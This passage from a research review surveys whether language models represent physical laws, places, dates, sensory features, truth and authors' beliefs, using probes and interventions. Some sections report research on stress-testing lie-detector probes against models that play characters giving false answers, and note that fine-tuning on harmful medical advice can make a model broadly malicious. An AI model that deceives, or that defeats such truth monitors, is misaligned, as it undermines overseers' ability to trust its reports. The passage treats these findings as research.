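When the new models were given 100 past positions, linear probes still recovered the force imprecisely, with an R² of about 0.9, but recovered the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). The models had apparently learned that planets move in ellipses, as Johannes Kepler discovered before Newton. When Liu and colleagues gave a model only the last two positions, probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

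Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a · Δt²,

where a is its acceleration. A model that sees only the last two positions already has everything in this formula except a, so it has to calculate the acceleration or something equivalent. In these simulations the sun was always the same, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position, and the model didn't have to learn how the force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes alone, without interventions.

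In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the tokens and next-token prediction but added other training signals. One was the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant throughout an orbit. Across five runs, also training the model to predict angular momentum reduced the average squared error of long forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14.

Christou and colleagues also fine-tuned nine versions of their model on 25 known forces per orbit. They scored the direction of the predicted forces, with 1 for the correct direction and 0 for a right angle to it. The ordinary model scored 0.34. The best version, which used positions relative to the sun and also learned to predict how its internal state would change, scored 0.54. So changes to the data and training can help, but none of these models recovered the force law from tokens.

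Vafa and colleagues mention that Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation with a neural network trained on orbits, but Lemos's group had built Newton's laws of motion into the network. Liu's group also relied on knowing what kind of law they were looking for when they chose a window of two positions.

### Good predictions without Newton

A model can predict well without using the law that a physicist would write down. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the model that represented ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than the one that represented forces, because small errors in position affected it less. Training to predict the next position therefore favoured Kepler's description of orbits over Newton's.

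The same may be true of the original data. Vafa and colleagues ignored the pull between planets and computed each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. Kepler's laws therefore predict every orbit in the training data exactly, and a model couldn't improve its predictions by also calculating forces. A model that learned to use ellipses would have recovered the rule the simulation used. But Liu and colleagues found ellipses only in their own models, so it isn't clear that Vafa's model learned to use them.

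The data may also fit more than one law. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare two laws of attraction towards a fixed centre. In suitable units, one gives an acceleration of 1/r² at distance r from the centre, and the other gives r. An object that starts at r = 1 with a sideways speed of 1 moves in the same circle under both laws, because both give an acceleration of 1 at that distance. Even an endless and perfectly accurate recording of this orbit couldn't show which law produced it.

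A different experiment could distinguish the two laws. If the object starts at rest at r = 2, its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. With the measurement noise that Yuan and Liu assume, 12 such releases are enough to identify the right law with a 1% chance of error. They prove that, for a broad range of possible laws, experimenters can recover the right law to any desired accuracy if and only if, for each pair of different laws, some available experiment distinguishes the two. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen's theorem about relations between meanings sets a similar condition for text.

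Vafa's model had more informative data than a single circular orbit would provide. A planet's distance from the sun varies along an elongated ellipse, so its acceleration at each point shows how the force changes with distance. The positions therefore contained evidence for the inverse-square law, but a model could predict them without using that law.

### States and laws

A state is how things are at a particular moment, such as the square the robot is on or the position and velocity of a planet. A law determines how any state will change, including states that never occurred in the training data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes understanding the state of the world from understanding the principles behind it.

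Probes and interventions can show that a model tracks a state, as they did for Othello. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that, to count as a world model, the representation must not follow trivially from the data or the task. For example, finding a planet's position in a model's activations would mean little if the model received that position as input.

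Evidence that a model has learned a law has to come from cases where rules that fit the training data equally well make different predictions. The impossible Othello boards are a good example. The programs that Jin and Rinard's model wrote for new grids are weaker evidence of the same kind, because the grids resembled those in training. For orbits, one could add a second heavy star or release a planet from rest. In either case, Newton's law would still predict the motion correctly, but Kepler's ellipses would not.

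Unlike the orbit data, many human documents state Newton's law, so a model can repeat it without applying it. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading chatbots of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. All three could surely have written down Newton's law, but most of their predictions of the force at the other times were poor. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) has models investigate simulated worlds with altered physics, to avoid laws they could remember. In one world, a model proposed that gravity weakens as 1/r, but missed a constant northward push on everything.

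The distinction between states and laws also applies to authors. An author's current belief about vaccines is a state, and how the author would respond to a new study is closer to a law. A model may be able to infer the belief from a few paragraphs. To learn how such people change their minds, it would need documents in which they encounter new evidence. Two authors who have read only studies they agree with may write alike until one reads a study that contradicts their views.

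## Measuring what models trained on ordinary text represent about the world

No simulator can list every fact behind a newspaper or a novel, so researchers who study models trained on ordinary text have to pick something narrow that they can check, such as the contents of a few beakers, the locations of cities, or how strongly people associate a word with a smell.

### Objects in a story

Suppose a story says that a chest contains only an old key, and then says "You pick up the key." The story never says that the chest is now empty, but it would be a mistake for the writer to have you then take an apple out of it.

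Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether models track such changes. They used BART and T5, which had learned to restore missing passages in ordinary text, a task similar to next-token prediction. They trained both models further on two kinds of text. TextWorld, a text adventure game, describes a player moving among rooms, chests and doors. Alchemy lists the contents of several beakers of coloured liquid, then gives human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing them.

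A linear probe then used the activations to classify statements such as "the chest is open" as true, false or still unknown. An object counted as correct only if the probe classified every statement about it correctly, and a whole situation only if every object in it was correct.

| Method | TextWorld, objects | TextWorld, whole situations | Alchemy, objects | Alchemy, whole situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
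| T5 | 96.9% | 53.8% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| T5 without the further training | 94.3% | 38.9% | 74.1% | 4.3% |
| Best model without pre-training | 81.2% | 14.4% | 62.8% | 1.5% |
| Guess each object's most common final state | 81.8% | 1.8% | 32.4% | 0% |
| Assume nothing has changed | 74.1% | 9.7% | 62.7% | 0% |

Guessing achieves 82%, which makes the 97% less impressive. But T5 did nearly as well on objects before it was trained on texts about chests or beakers, and networks trained only on those texts did no better than simple guesses. Most of the ability to track objects therefore came from ordinary text.

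Li and colleagues tested whether the models used this information with two computer-generated texts that began with the same beakers. One text then described emptying the first beaker, and the other described emptying the second. The researchers copied the activations for the second beaker from the second text into the first, which should have made the model treat both beakers as empty, a situation neither text described. T5 then wrote instructions that made sense with both beakers empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts.

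*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) judged models on Alchemy by their predictions instead of using probes, and reported less favourable results, contrary to those of Li, Nye and Andreas. Adding explicit statements of the beakers' contents to the training text improved both the models' tracking and their predictions. These results fit the low scores for whole situations, since a model that is wrong about one beaker in four will often write an impossible instruction. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Tehenan, Moya and colleagues used probes and interventions on descriptions of where objects stand, and found evidence that large models represent the layout linearly and use it.

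In all of these tests, the input text supplies the facts. But a model given just the name "Caspian Sea" can represent the sea's location only if it learned that location in training.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 the names of 39,585 places, each without any other text. They trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of its name. They also probed for the locations of places in the United States and New York City, and for three kinds of date. They used versions of Llama 2 without post-training, so the results reflect what the models learned from documents.

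| What the probe predicts | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Location, whole world | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location, United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location, New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Publication date of a news headline | 0.56 | 0.75 |

More powerful probes did hardly any better. Accuracy was lowest for New York, probably because few documents mention a particular school or housing project.

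Gurnee and Tegmark raised the objection that a model might represent only which country each place is in. The probe could then learn from its training examples where each country is and put every French town in the middle of France. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than the place itself, so guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error was 0.07 when the probe had trained on other places in the same country and 0.16 when it hadn't. The probe tended to place a left-out country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century made almost no difference (0.115 and 0.119).

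They also found a neuron in the smallest model whose activity followed the release dates of songs, films and books (a correlation of 0.77). They gave the model the title and creator of a famous work, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron's activity at different values. This changed the model's predicted decade for all three works they tried. Yida Chen's experiment provides the corresponding evidence for locations, since moving a city's internal coordinates made models worse at naming its country.

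### How far word associations go

Older programs represent each word by a vector computed from the words that tend to appear near it, and that vector is the same in every sentence. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) took the names of Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures, averaged the vectors of the words in each name, and gave the averages to the same kind of probe. He also tried vectors that each represent a whole Wikipedia article and so distinguish, for example, Paris in France from Paris in Texas. The table covers the names for which he had such a vector.

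| Representation | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Places, median error | Year of death, R² | Year of death, median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of fixed word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Fixed vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

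So word associations alone are enough for a rough map and timeline. High R² values are also easier to reach than they seem. A predictor that knew each place's country and always answered with the average location in that country would score 0.96 or more. Within countries, the latitudes predicted from Llama 2 correlated only weakly with the true ones (about 0.35). When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every method did worse than giving the same average location for every place. With the Americas left out, Llama 2's median error in longitude was about 150 degrees.

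Barenholtz rightly concludes that accurate decoding can't by itself distinguish a representation of the world from associations among words, but his results suggest that the models contain more information about the world than the fixed vectors do. Pythia and the article vectors have nearly the same R² on places, yet Pythia's median error is half as large. When he removed everything in Llama 2's activations that a place's country could predict, a new probe ordered places within countries better than the original probe had, with a correlation of about 0.55. The original probe had made little use of this finer information because getting the country right reduced its error most. Country alone also can't explain Gurnee and Tegmark's R² of 0.80 for places in the United States, although state could explain much of it.

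The results for dates are similar. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used commercial models that turn a text into a single vector. They subtracted the vectors of early texts from those of late ones, then ranked other texts by how far they lay in the resulting direction. This put American presidents' State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019 in fairly accurate chronological order. A speech usually mentions the wars and laws of its year, so here too the vocabulary may be enough to date it.

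Barenholtz also looked for the words that carry information about location. Places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and places further west had vectors closer to those of the names of American universities. Each of these words is more common in texts about some parts of the world than others, even though none of them specifies a location.

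### Why nearby places occur together

Place names occur together in text largely because of geography, so a model that has learned which names occur together can also have learned geography. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens, using the seasons as its main example.

Suppose "ski" and "December" are both 50% more common than average in text about the winter half of the year, and 50% less common in text about the summer half. If nothing else connects them, they appear together (1.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 times as often as chance would predict. "August" has the opposite pattern, so "ski" and "August" appear together only 0.75 times as often. More generally, let tᵢ be the time of year that word i is most associated with, and let the function g describe how its frequency rises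 and falls around that time:

P(i | t) = P(i) · [1 + g(t − tᵢ)].

Averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K depends only on the gap between the two words' seasons. The season is a latent variable, and the frequencies of pairs of words reveal how far apart the words are in it.

The same reasoning applies to places, with distance instead of the gap between seasons. Karkada and colleagues prove that if how often two place names appear together depends only on the distance between the places, their word vectors vary in regular waves across the map. A linear probe can recover locations from the longest waves, and shorter ones add detail. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted patterns for the 48 contiguous US states in word vectors and, less clearly, in a language model's activations.

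They also deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, because the use of words like "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" also varies with the season. So a model could learn that two villages are close even if no document mentions both, provided that documents about each mention the same river, dialect and bus company.

Piantadosi and Hill had this kind of inference in mind when they argued that a model can recover relations from text because those relations produced the text. Location affects which places people write about together, so co-occurrence is evidence of location. The sceptic's better point is that colonial history also affects which places people write about together, and in what vocabulary. Barenholtz proposes testing places whose location differs from what their names and associations suggest. The Falkland Islands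 would be a good case, since much of the writing about them is British but they lie off Argentina.

Distances alone can't show which way is north, just as lists of Othello moves can't show which corner of the board is A1. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that their probes learned the conversion to latitude and longitude from the labelled examples, which would explain why the probes misplaced countries missing from those examples. A model could still learn direction from documents that describe one town as north of another.

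Knowing facts about familiar places also differs from being able to describe unfamiliar ones. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on locations in Los Angeles and London that were absent from their training data. The models described these locations better when given each one as a learned vector than when given its coordinates as text.

None of these measurements separates the facts from what authors believe. Nearly everyone who writes about the location of Paris is right about it, so a map of where authors think cities are would look almost the same as a map of where the cities actually are.

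### Smell, touch and movement

People often write about where cities are and when kings died, but they have less reason to describe which body parts they use to climb a ladder, because readers already know.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings of about 4,442 English words with people's. The human ratings came from two surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven of the rating scales measure qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six measure how much people experience it through a given sense, and five measure how much they experience it through actions with a part of the body, such as the hands or the torso. The researchers gave four chatbots nearly the same instructions as the participants.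 According to the developers' published information, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images.

An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), gives correlations between the average human ratings and those of the two OpenAI models.

| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
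| Median of scales not about senses or movement | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of scales about senses and movement | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through actions of the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Both models' correlations for how pleasant a word is were above 0.9. The gap between the medians was 0.29 for GPT-3.5 and 0.20 for GPT-4, so learning from images didn't remove it.

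People also disagree with one another, so the 2025 study tested whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as they agreed among themselves. It found no evidence that the models fell short in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. All six of those comparisons on the senses and movement involved GPT-4. By this test, GPT-3.5 matched people on four of the seven general scales and PaLM on two.

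Participants rate how much smell contributes to the experience of a flower. A model could get this right from sentences about perfume and bouquets, without knowing what a rose smells like, so the low scores are surprising. They may be partly due to chatbots not using everything they have learned when they give a rating. *Words that make SENSE* (2026), which trains a program to predict such ratings directly from word vectors, cites earlier studies that found correlations between word vectors and people's perceptual experience.

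Colour is the sensory subject that text conveys best. Gurnee and Tegmark mention work by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who found that language models' representations reflect the perceptual structure of colours. Karkada and colleagues point to later models that arrange hues in a circle. People born blind also learn about colour through language. According to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*, they agree with sighted people more about the colours of things like bananas and stop signs than about those of artefacts whose colour has no function. Speakers have a reason to mention the colour of a stop sign, but not that of a particular mug.

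In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the 2025 study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience is already contained in language itself. If many people have written that velvet is soft, a model trained on their sentences has learned indirectly from their sense of touch.

### Did the images make the difference?

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most closely related to sight. How strongly a scale related to sight in the human ratings explained about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that learning from images helped.

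Training on images may have helped GPT-4 improve on GPT-3.5, but the models differ in other ways too. The amount of text, model size and post-training could all matter, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about either model to separate the causes. GPT-4 also improved on actions of the foot and leg, where pictures seem less likely to help. Gemini was trained on images too, yet on every sensory scale, including sight, its ratings agreed with people's less well than people's ratings agreed with one another.

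All four systems had also had post-training, so even GPT-3.5 and PaLM weren't strictly text-only models. A clean comparison would train two models of the same size on the same text, add images for only one of them, and test both before any post-training. The geographical comparisons have a similar weakness, because the models were trained on different text. Llama 2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is why Llama 2 did so much better. Barenholtz's fixed vectors came from other collections of text.

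### Matching words to pictures without captions

A learner might be able to connect words to pictures by matching how the two sets are arranged, although Bender and Koller argued that nothing could connect English text to a pile of unlabelled photographs. Suppose one model has learned vectors for "cat", "dog" and "truck" from text, and another has sorted photographs into three groups by appearance. If "cat" and "dog" are close together and "truck" is far from both, and two of the photo groups are close together and the third is far away, the third group is probably the trucks. Swapping the cats and the dogs would fit just as well. Adding lions to both sets could settle which is which, if lions are closer to cats than to dogs in both.

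*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews research that does this. Schnaus and colleagues matched ten categories of image to ten words by comparing distances, without any labelled pairs, and in the best case matched all ten correctly. They then used the method to classify images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories, and were right 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. If the image model never learned from captions, this is a small version of the task that Bender and Koller called impossible, though sorting pictures into ten categories is much easier than their example of counting the jumping dogs in a picture.

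A few known pairs of words and images make it much easier to match new ones. In an experiment by Aho and colleagues, a program had to match two new words to two new images, so guessing would be right half the time. The program was right about 80% of the time when given 21 known pairs, and about 90% when given 83.

Ramidi and Scharp hold that models trained separately on text, images, sound and brain recordings come to share an underlying geometry. The strength of the evidence varies. In one study they cite, the similarities among words in two language models correlated with those in listeners' brain activity at only about 0.06 and 0.09, which is far from a shared geometry.

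Some researchers go further and argue that models converge because they are all approaching the same fundamental reality, a claim called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Ramidi and Scharp reject this inference. The common structure could come from training methods, which are often similar, or from the way human brains process information. It could also be local to the environments in which people live. People also chose what to photograph and what to write about. A text-only model might learn to associate birds and aeroplanes with the sky, and an image model might group them because photographers usually point the camera upwards. This match would help connect the word "bird" to pictures of birds, whether or not it reflects any deeper similarity between birds and aeroplanes.

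## Measuring whether models represent truth or an author's beliefs

A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting what is true, what the author believes, or only how often people write such statements. To tell which, researchers need statements on which the three differ, unlike "Paris is in France", which is true, widely believed, and often written.

| Statement | True? | Does the author believe it? | Do people often write it? |
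|---|---|---|---|
| A chemistry handbook gives the melting point of an obscure compound | Yes | Yes | No |
| A doctor sincerely warns that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis | No | Yes | Yes |
| A flat-earther argues that the earth is a disc | No | Yes | No |
| A dishonest seller calls a crashed car accident-free | No | No | Yes |

If a probe tracked truth, its score would be high only for the melting point. If it tracked the author's belief, the score would be high for everything except the car, and if it tracked frequency, it would be high for the knuckles and the car. Many studies have instead used statements like "Tripoli is a city in Libya", which would score high in all three cases.

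### Popular myths and Professor Smith

TruthfulQA, an early test by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, looked only at models' answers. It consists of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong, many of them about urban legends and common misunderstandings. Andreas writes that the results depended on the text that came before the questions. When some ordinary questions and answers came first, about 38% of the models' answers were true. Large models did worse than small ones, perhaps because they were better at predicting the popular answer.

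In another version, the text said that a Professor Smith had thought carefully about the answers and wanted them to be true. This raised the share of true answers to 58%. When the text contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience instead, the share fell below 20%. Neither text gave any information about the test questions.

The models are long out of date, but the results show that they had learned more than the most popular answer to each question. The same model could repeat a myth or correct it, depending on who seemed to be writing, though even as Professor Smith the models got 42% of the questions wrong. Andreas treats this as evidence that models represent an author's desires, in this case the desire to inform. But the texts also changed what the author seemed to believe, since many conspiracy theorists want to inform people and are wrong. The models also didn't need to represent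 truth to produce this result. Many articles debunk popular myths, so a model could learn from them what careful writers say about knuckles.

### Probes for true and false statements

Other researchers looked for truth in models' activations. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected about 6,000 true and false statements on subjects such as animals, companies and chemical elements, and trained probes to classify them using the activations of OPT 6.7B, a text-only model. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on a sixth, to check that it hadn't learned something specific to one subject. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this with LLaMA 30B, another text-only model. Their probes were right between 69% and 97% of the time, depending on the subject and layer.

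Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts fell from over 80% to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. This could happen if the probes responded to whether "earth" and "orbit the sun" usually go together, because adding "doesn't" hardly changes that. They also trained new probes on all the original sentences and negated sentences about companies. On negated scientific facts, the new probes were right only 53% to 60% of the time.

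Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to find truth without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs made up of a statement and its negation. If p⁺ is the probe's output for the statement and p⁻ its output for the negation, training minimises the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small when at least one output is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues often got over 80% accuracy, but only 62% with GPT-J, the only model they tested that had the standard design for next-token prediction.

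With LLaMA 30B, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were between 50% and 57% accurate, although they satisfied the formula almost perfectly. In two of the three layers tested, the probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Their average output was at least 0.97 for sentences without a negation and at most 0.04 for sentences with one. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to prevent this, but the adjustment didn't work on these sentences.

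A better adjustment might fix that problem, but Levinstein and Herrmann also have a more general objection. The probabilities of any claim and its negation add up to 1, whether the claim is "the earth is round" or "most people believe that the earth is round", so consistency can't distinguish truth from popular opinion. Labels don't solve the problem either, because researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and those are mostly statements that educated people agree on. A probe trained on them may have learned to detect what textbooks state or what most Westerners believe.

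Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark were more optimistic in *The Geometry of Truth* (2024). They found that large models represent truth approximately as a direction in their activations, and they tested whether the direction might only reflect how likely a sentence was. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) cites other work in which pushing activations along such a direction made models more truthful. Probes of this kind learn from negated statements as well as plain ones, which addresses the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found, but it doesn't answer their more general objection, because the statements are about matters that hardly anyone disagrees about, such as which country a city is in.

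### A character who is wrong

Novelists and reporters often write about people who are mistaken, so a model may have to keep a character's beliefs separate from the facts to predict their text well. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested this with short stories in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of two versions. A sentence after the story stated that the pitcher contained either almond milk or oat milk. The researchers trained linear probes to classify this sentence as true or false, according to either the facts of the story or Noor's beliefs.

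They probed the attention heads of Mistral 7B Instruct, a post-trained model. Attention heads are the components that move information between words. Probes on many heads could recover the facts of the story. On most heads, probes did no better than chance at identifying the character's belief, but on a group in the middle layers they were over 80% accurate. A linear probe couldn't do this from two separate clues, the type of milk and whether Noor saw the swap, because the almond milk sentence matches her belief only if she saw the swap, and the oat milk sentence only if she didn't. The model had therefore probably already combined the clues.

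When Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral what the characters believed, it was right for 95% of stories in which the character had seen the change, but only 33% of stories in which the character hadn't. They then pushed its activations in the direction for false sentences that the character believes. Accuracy rose to 66% for characters who hadn't seen the change and fell to 85% for those who had. Mistral got both versions of a story right 58% of the time, up from 31%. Pushing in random directions had almost no effect. The method worked less well on a DeepSeek chatbot. Its accuracy on mistaken characters rose from 47% to 74%, but it got both versions right only 38% of the time, up from 37%, so the intervention mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

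The comparison included one text-only model, LLaMA 65B. Without any intervention, it got both versions right for 51% of stories, while guessing would give 25%. This is modest evidence that a model can learn to follow other people's beliefs from documents alone.

Inferring an author's beliefs is more like a harder task in the same study, in which the model had to infer a character's beliefs from the character's actions. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, got both versions right only 40% of the time on this task, compared with 97% when the story described what the character saw.

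### Playing a flat-earther

A chatbot can also write as a character with false beliefs. A probe can then show whether the model's activations match the character's beliefs or the facts. Recent studies of this have used post-trained models, which are trained to answer truthfully as a helpful assistant.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three chatbots play 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They collected the characters' false answers and true answers the same models gave as ordinary assistants. They then placed both kinds of answer after the instructions to play the character, so that a probe couldn't use the instructions to tell them apart.

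They also designed three tests in which the true answer lacks a property that usually goes with truth:

- Likelihood: the earlier text includes a scoring rule that rewards false answers, so a false answer is more likely to come next.
- The character's belief: the model plays someone like Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
- Following instructions: the model has to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two possible answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

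The table gives results for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Each figure is the probability that a probe ranks a true answer above a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe always ranks the false answer higher.

| What the probe learned from | 15 characters | Likelihood | Character's belief | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements and their negations | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
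| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Simple statements, negations and forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first three probes scored the wrong sum in the right brackets higher, so they were partly detecting whether the model followed instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe to avoid this by including questions in its training data that the model was told to answer incorrectly. Its perfect scores on the three tests are therefore not surprising, but it also did very well on the 15 characters, none of which were in its training data. Llama's activations evidently still distinguish true answers from false ones while it plays a flat-earther, even though some probes don't detect the difference. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly found that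 a truth probe can fail even when a linear probe could still recover the truth from the activations.

However, the researchers kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly, so the new probe might be tracking what is true, what most people now accept, or what the assistant would say. Testing the probe on a popular myth that the assistant repeats would help separate these possibilities.

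### When the score moves

Sturgeon and colleagues had chatbots play historical characters such as Charles Darwin. They compared false statements the character would have believed, such as one about light travelling through an invisible aether, with false statements on similar topics the character would have rejected. On their probe's scale, 0 was the average score for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

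Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. True statements that the character would accept scored 0.86. When researchers challenged a false belief the model had stated, it stood by the claim 14% of the time. More extensive character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model then stood by such claims 62% of the time.

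The largest change came from training a model on harmful medical advice, which raised the score of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. Such training can make a model malicious in general. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) also found that narrow training can have wide effects, there on a model's answers about itself.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate false statements a character would have believed from those they would have rejected. This probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. The model may therefore represent what Darwin would have believed separately from what is true, although the second probe could instead have learned to recognize theories that sound outdated.

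Other studies found much larger shifts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on factual and non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They included examples from an "opposite day" game, in which the model has to give wrong answers, so that the probe wouldn't just detect the expected reply. They had Gemma 3 27B process a conversation in which a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, while its scores for basic science questions changed little.

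In another conversation, two copies of a chatbot argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's scores swung back and forth with each speaker. The scores hardly changed after a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. A probe that tracked the current speaker's beliefs would behave this way, since people who write science fiction don't usually believe it. But the study covered only a few conversations, and the researchers think the model is adapting to a role rather than changing its beliefs.

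In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. They used probes that had been trained on uncontroversial statements, with neither instruction given. The probes remained accurate on ordinary facts for both characters. On disputed claims that liberals tend to endorse, a linear probe assigned a median probability of truth of 86% when the model had no character, 98% when it played the liberal, and below 50% when it played the conservative.

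The model's knowledge of these characters probably came mostly from documents. Kozlowski and colleagues measured how 33 scales, such as good–bad and soft–hard, relate to one another in the model's activations for each character. They measured the same relationships in word vectors trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the two characters correlated at 0.67 with the differences between the two sets of word vectors.

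The scores may move when documents disagree about the topic, which would fit most of these results. Many people write sincerely about chakras, machine consciousness and election fraud from opposing sides, but few modern authors defend the aether. Von Klinski and colleagues showed that the scores also depend on how the probe was trained, so studies that used different probes are hard to compare. It is also unclear how much of the stability on ordinary facts comes from post-training. Running the same tests on the same models before post-training would help show this.

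### Whether a text-only model has beliefs

Even a perfect truth probe would leave open whether the model believes anything. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim p. They take the model's probabilities for what follows the question "Is it the case that p?" and calculate

cr(p) = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)],

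where as(p) is the total probability of all the ways to agree and ds(p) that of all the ways to disagree. If agreement has a probability of 0.6, disagreement 0.2 and evasive replies 0.2, then cr(p) is 0.75.

In a text-only model, this number would depend heavily on the preceding text. On a TruthfulQA question, it would probably differ after an introduction to Professor Smith and after a list of conspiracy theories. Andreas would say that neither value is the model's own belief. In his view, if the training documents were written by authors with incompatible beliefs, we have no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any particular claim. He attributes beliefs only to the authors the model represents in each text, as with the toy encyclopedia.

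The best reply is that real documents, unlike the encyclopedia, give a model a reason to favour one set of claims over the other. People who are right about the capital of Australia all give the same answer, because they are describing the same world, while people who are wrong may give different answers. A model could therefore save space by storing the fact once and adjusting it for each author, as in Williams's example of the writer who is bad at geography. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that tracking the truth can help a system achieve other goals, and that whether language models do so is largely an empirical question. The stable scores on ordinary facts are some evidence that models store facts this way, though only for models with post-training.

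There is also some evidence against a common core beneath all the characters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on one character's preferences and applied them to another character. In 28 of 30 pairs, the predictions were closer to the first character's preferences than to the default assistant's. But characters could share the same facts and still have different preferences. The reply to Andreas therefore works best for facts that most informed authors agree on. For claims that divide authors, a text-only model may well have nothing beyond its estimate of what each kind of author thinks.

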